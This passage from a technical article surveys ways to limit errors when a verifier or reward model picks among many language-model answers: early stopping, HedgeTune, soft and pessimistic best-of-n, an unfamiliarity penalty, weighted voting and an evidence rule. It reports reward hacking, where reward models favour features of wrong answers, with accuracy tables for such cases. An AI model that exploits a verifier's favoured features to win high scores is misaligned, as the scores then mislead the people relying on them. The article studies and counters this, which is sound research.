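Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit of selection if precision is calculated over a whole benchmark. On the invented benchmark of easy and hard questions, verifier gain would be 50 points, while the real gain would be at most 32. The measure is still useful for comparing verifiers. In a test with 144 pairs of models, it predicted the actual gain from resampling better with ten attempts than with three.

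Switching to a verifier from a different model family adds little compute if the new verifier is about the same size. It can remove preferences that the old verifier shares with the generator, but not those that judges from different families share, as in Zhou's experiments. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it.

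### Stopping before accuracy falls

A developer who cannot improve the verifier can still draw fewer candidates. It is hard to choose how many, because the best n differs between questions and the system has no labels when it answers them.

Yano and colleagues' method, tail-tension early stopping, estimates the stopping point from the scores alone. As candidates arrive, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores, and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the method puts the means and spreads into the earlier formula for the turning point n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates, but never before it has drawn 32.

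Stopping early could do harm when correct answers have the lower mean and the larger spread. As a precaution, Yano and colleagues propose stopping only when the two groups' means are at least one point apart. In their data, this reduces the share of cases where stopping could do harm from 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 candidates, for the four reward models discussed earlier.

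| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Reward-hacking cases, no stopping | Reward-hacking cases, early stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

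Early stopping saved a fifth to a third of the compute and barely changed overall accuracy. It helped in the reward-hacking cases, but much less than it could have. With the smallest Skywork model, always stopping at 32 candidates would have given 15.8% accuracy in those cases, twice that of the early-stopping rule.

As explained earlier, n* can lie far above the n with the best accuracy. If a favoured feature gives some wrong answers the highest scores, the two-group fit may also take them for the correct group. The rule therefore works better against erratic scores than against a strongly favoured feature.

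With some trusted labels, a developer can choose n without these assumptions. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of answers whose verifier scores and true quality are both known. It ranks the answers by score and looks for the n at which expected quality stops rising. In the toy case with one feature ranked above everything, solving for this n gives 5.03, which rounds to the correct value of five.

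HedgeTune assumes that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can stop at the first peak when there are two. It also gives the same setting for easy and hard questions. For plain best-of-n, it adds little to the audit described earlier, which already shows accuracy at every n up to the size of the pool.

### Relying less on the highest score

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks the final answer at random from the candidates, each with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n.

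In the pens problem, where the wrong candidate B has the highest score, a random choice is correct 40% of the time. Soft best-of-n is correct 43% of the time at λ = 2, but only 8% at λ = 20. The scores contain some information about correctness, and a small λ uses it without relying entirely on the top score.

HedgeTune sets λ so that, among the answers the rule would select, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality. When Khalaf and colleagues deliberately reversed the highest scores, this gave about 10% higher quality than plain best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates, even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong. With small reward models trained on preference data, soft best-of-n reached the peak quality of plain best-of-n and avoided the later decline. Where a higher score always meant lower true quality, the best λ was zero, so the verifier was of no use.

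*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a more cautious rule, often described as pessimistic. It penalises the selection for moving away from the model's usual outputs, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. The penalty makes a candidate's chance of selection grow only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A candidate ten points above the cutoff is then ten times as likely to win as one a single point above it. Under soft best-of-n at λ = 1, it would be about 8,000 times as likely, so a single extreme score has far more influence there.

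The rule assumes that the verifier is reliable on typical answers, and in theory it keeps accuracy from falling as n grows. Yu and colleagues report that it also does this in practice, but that for most combinations of generator and reward model it struggles to beat plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They call it too conservative because it penalises unusual answers whether or not they are good.

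*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts its caution to the distribution of scores. It relies more on very high scores when they are rare, and is more pessimistic when the distribution has a heavy upper tail. Its penalty uses the Tsallis divergence, a family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences. However, Yano and colleagues point out that plain best-of-n keeps improving if the heavy tail consists mainly of correct answers, in which case a pessimistic rule would lose accuracy.

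These softer rules still give a higher-scoring candidate at least as good a chance as a lower-scoring one. They can reduce the advantage of a favoured wrong answer but can't put a correct answer ahead of it. Yu and colleagues' own method, called "caution", can do so because it changes the scores:

adjusted score = score − λ · unfamiliarity.

One way to measure an answer's unfamiliarity is to train a small network on typical answers from the generator. The network learns to predict the numbers that a middle layer of the reward model produces for each answer. When its prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those it trained on. Training needs no correctness labels, and the check adds about as much computation at selection time as scoring the answer.

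The table shows the accuracy of answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, first at the best n and then at n = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The network was trained only on GSM8K.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
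| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, penalizing unfamiliar answers prevented most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty also worked better than using the reward model's score alone, but choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better still. The scores on those benchmarks were too misleading for the penalty to correct.

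Some of the gain may come from the answer's format. In one of the paper's examples, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

Caution penalizes answers that are unfamiliar to the network, so it relies on misleading answers being unusual. A phrase as common as "let me verify" would probably escape the penalty, while a rare but correct approach to a hard question might be penalized.

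### Limiting what the judge can decide

Majority voting doesn't use a verifier, so the features a verifier favours can't affect the result, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. If 30% of candidates are correct and 40% share one wrong answer, a vote among many candidates will almost always select the wrong answer, even though coverage is close to 100%. A judge can select the correct answer in such cases but may also overturn a correct vote.

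Ji and colleagues combine the two by giving more votes to candidates that the judge ranks higher. Suppose eight candidates get points by rank, from eight for the first to one for the last, and each candidate's number of votes is its points squared. If two candidates are correct and rank first and second, they have 64 + 49 = 113 votes. The other six have 91 votes in total, so the correct answer wins even if all six agree on the same wrong answer. If the correct candidates rank first and fourth, they have only 89 votes and could lose.

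On 81,390 pools of eight candidates, a random candidate was correct 42.5% of the time, the majority vote 63.82% and the judge's top-ranked candidate 69.04%. Combining the vote with the judge gave 70.82% to 70.95% across several weighting strengths, about 7 points better than voting but less than 2 points better than the judge alone.

Whether to trust the judge or the vote depends on how common correct answers are. On questions where more than 62.5% of the generator's answers were correct, the judge's choice was 3.22 points less accurate than the vote. The judge's advantage also shrank from 13.5 points with two candidates to no measurable advantage with 14 or 16. Its cost per 1,000 additional correct answers rose from about $0.10 with two candidates to $6.28 with 14.

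The vote may have been unusually weak in these experiments. To get more varied answers to multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the generator to consider a different option each time. The generator could reject that option, but the instruction may have spread the votes more widely than ordinary sampling would. In one setting without extended reasoning, the vote was correct only 20.3% of the time, while the judge's top choice was correct 57.7% of the time.

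A stricter approach lets the judge overrule the majority only if it can point to evidence. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that returns the majority answer unless the judge's choice occurs word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority answer does not. If neither occurs there, the system may return a new answer that the verifier has worked out, but only if that answer occurs word for word in the documents. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup, the majority says Doha, and the judge prefers a fluent argument for Dubai. The system returns Doha if the documents mention it.

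With four candidates per question from small models, the rule produced these results:

| Selection by | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% |

On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, the rule gets six more questions right than the vote and five more than the judge. Its advantage over the judge is not statistically significant on either benchmark. In a separate test on 30 HotpotQA questions, the judge scored 10 points lower than the vote, a difference of only three questions.

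The arithmetic problems in GSM8K have no documents to cite, so the verifier derives and checks its own answer, and the system returns that answer if it has the required form. Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K result therefore measures how well the verifier solves problems rather than the effect of citing evidence, and the gain may have little to do with selection.

For questions about documents, the rule limits the harm a judge can do, because the judge can replace a correct majority answer only if its own wrong answer is in the documents and the correct one isn't. This can still happen when the correct answer is a paraphrase, or when the documents mention many plausible names. If there are no documents but the judge can solve the question, making it commit to an answer before it compares the candidates offers similar protection.

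### When every candidate is wrong

If no candidate is correct, more sampling may produce a correct one, but only slowly on hard questions. Adding a second generator is an alternative, but different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two gained only 1.6 points, whereas it would have gained about 5 if their failures had been independent.

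The system can also move compute from easy questions to hard ones. With accept/reject verdicts, it can stop at the first accepted candidate. On CodeContests, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same accuracy. Using the saved compute on unsolved questions raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small because none of the generators ever solved most of the problems.

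A verifier that writes its own answers, as in the evidence rule, can succeed when all the candidates have failed. It is then acting as another generator, so its answers need checking too.

The table summarises what each remedy can do.

| Remedy | Random error | Favoured feature | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to one judge | removes noise between calls | no help, and may strengthen it | no help |
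| Several different verifiers | reduces it | helps unless they share the preference | no help |
| Verifier from another family | little effect by itself | helps if the preference is specific to the family | no help |
| Smaller or tuned n | limits a decline at large n | limits the damage | may stop too soon |
| Soft or pessimistic selection | limits the effect of extreme scores | limits the damage | no help |
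| Caution | may help if the errors fall on unusual answers | helps if the feature is unusual | no help |
| Voting combined with judging | reduces it | helps if the correct answer is common enough | no help |
| Overruling the vote only on evidence | blocks some errors | blocks answers without evidence | helps only if the verifier supplies an answer |
| More candidates or a second generator | no help | may find more favoured wrong answers | can help, but slowly on hard questions |
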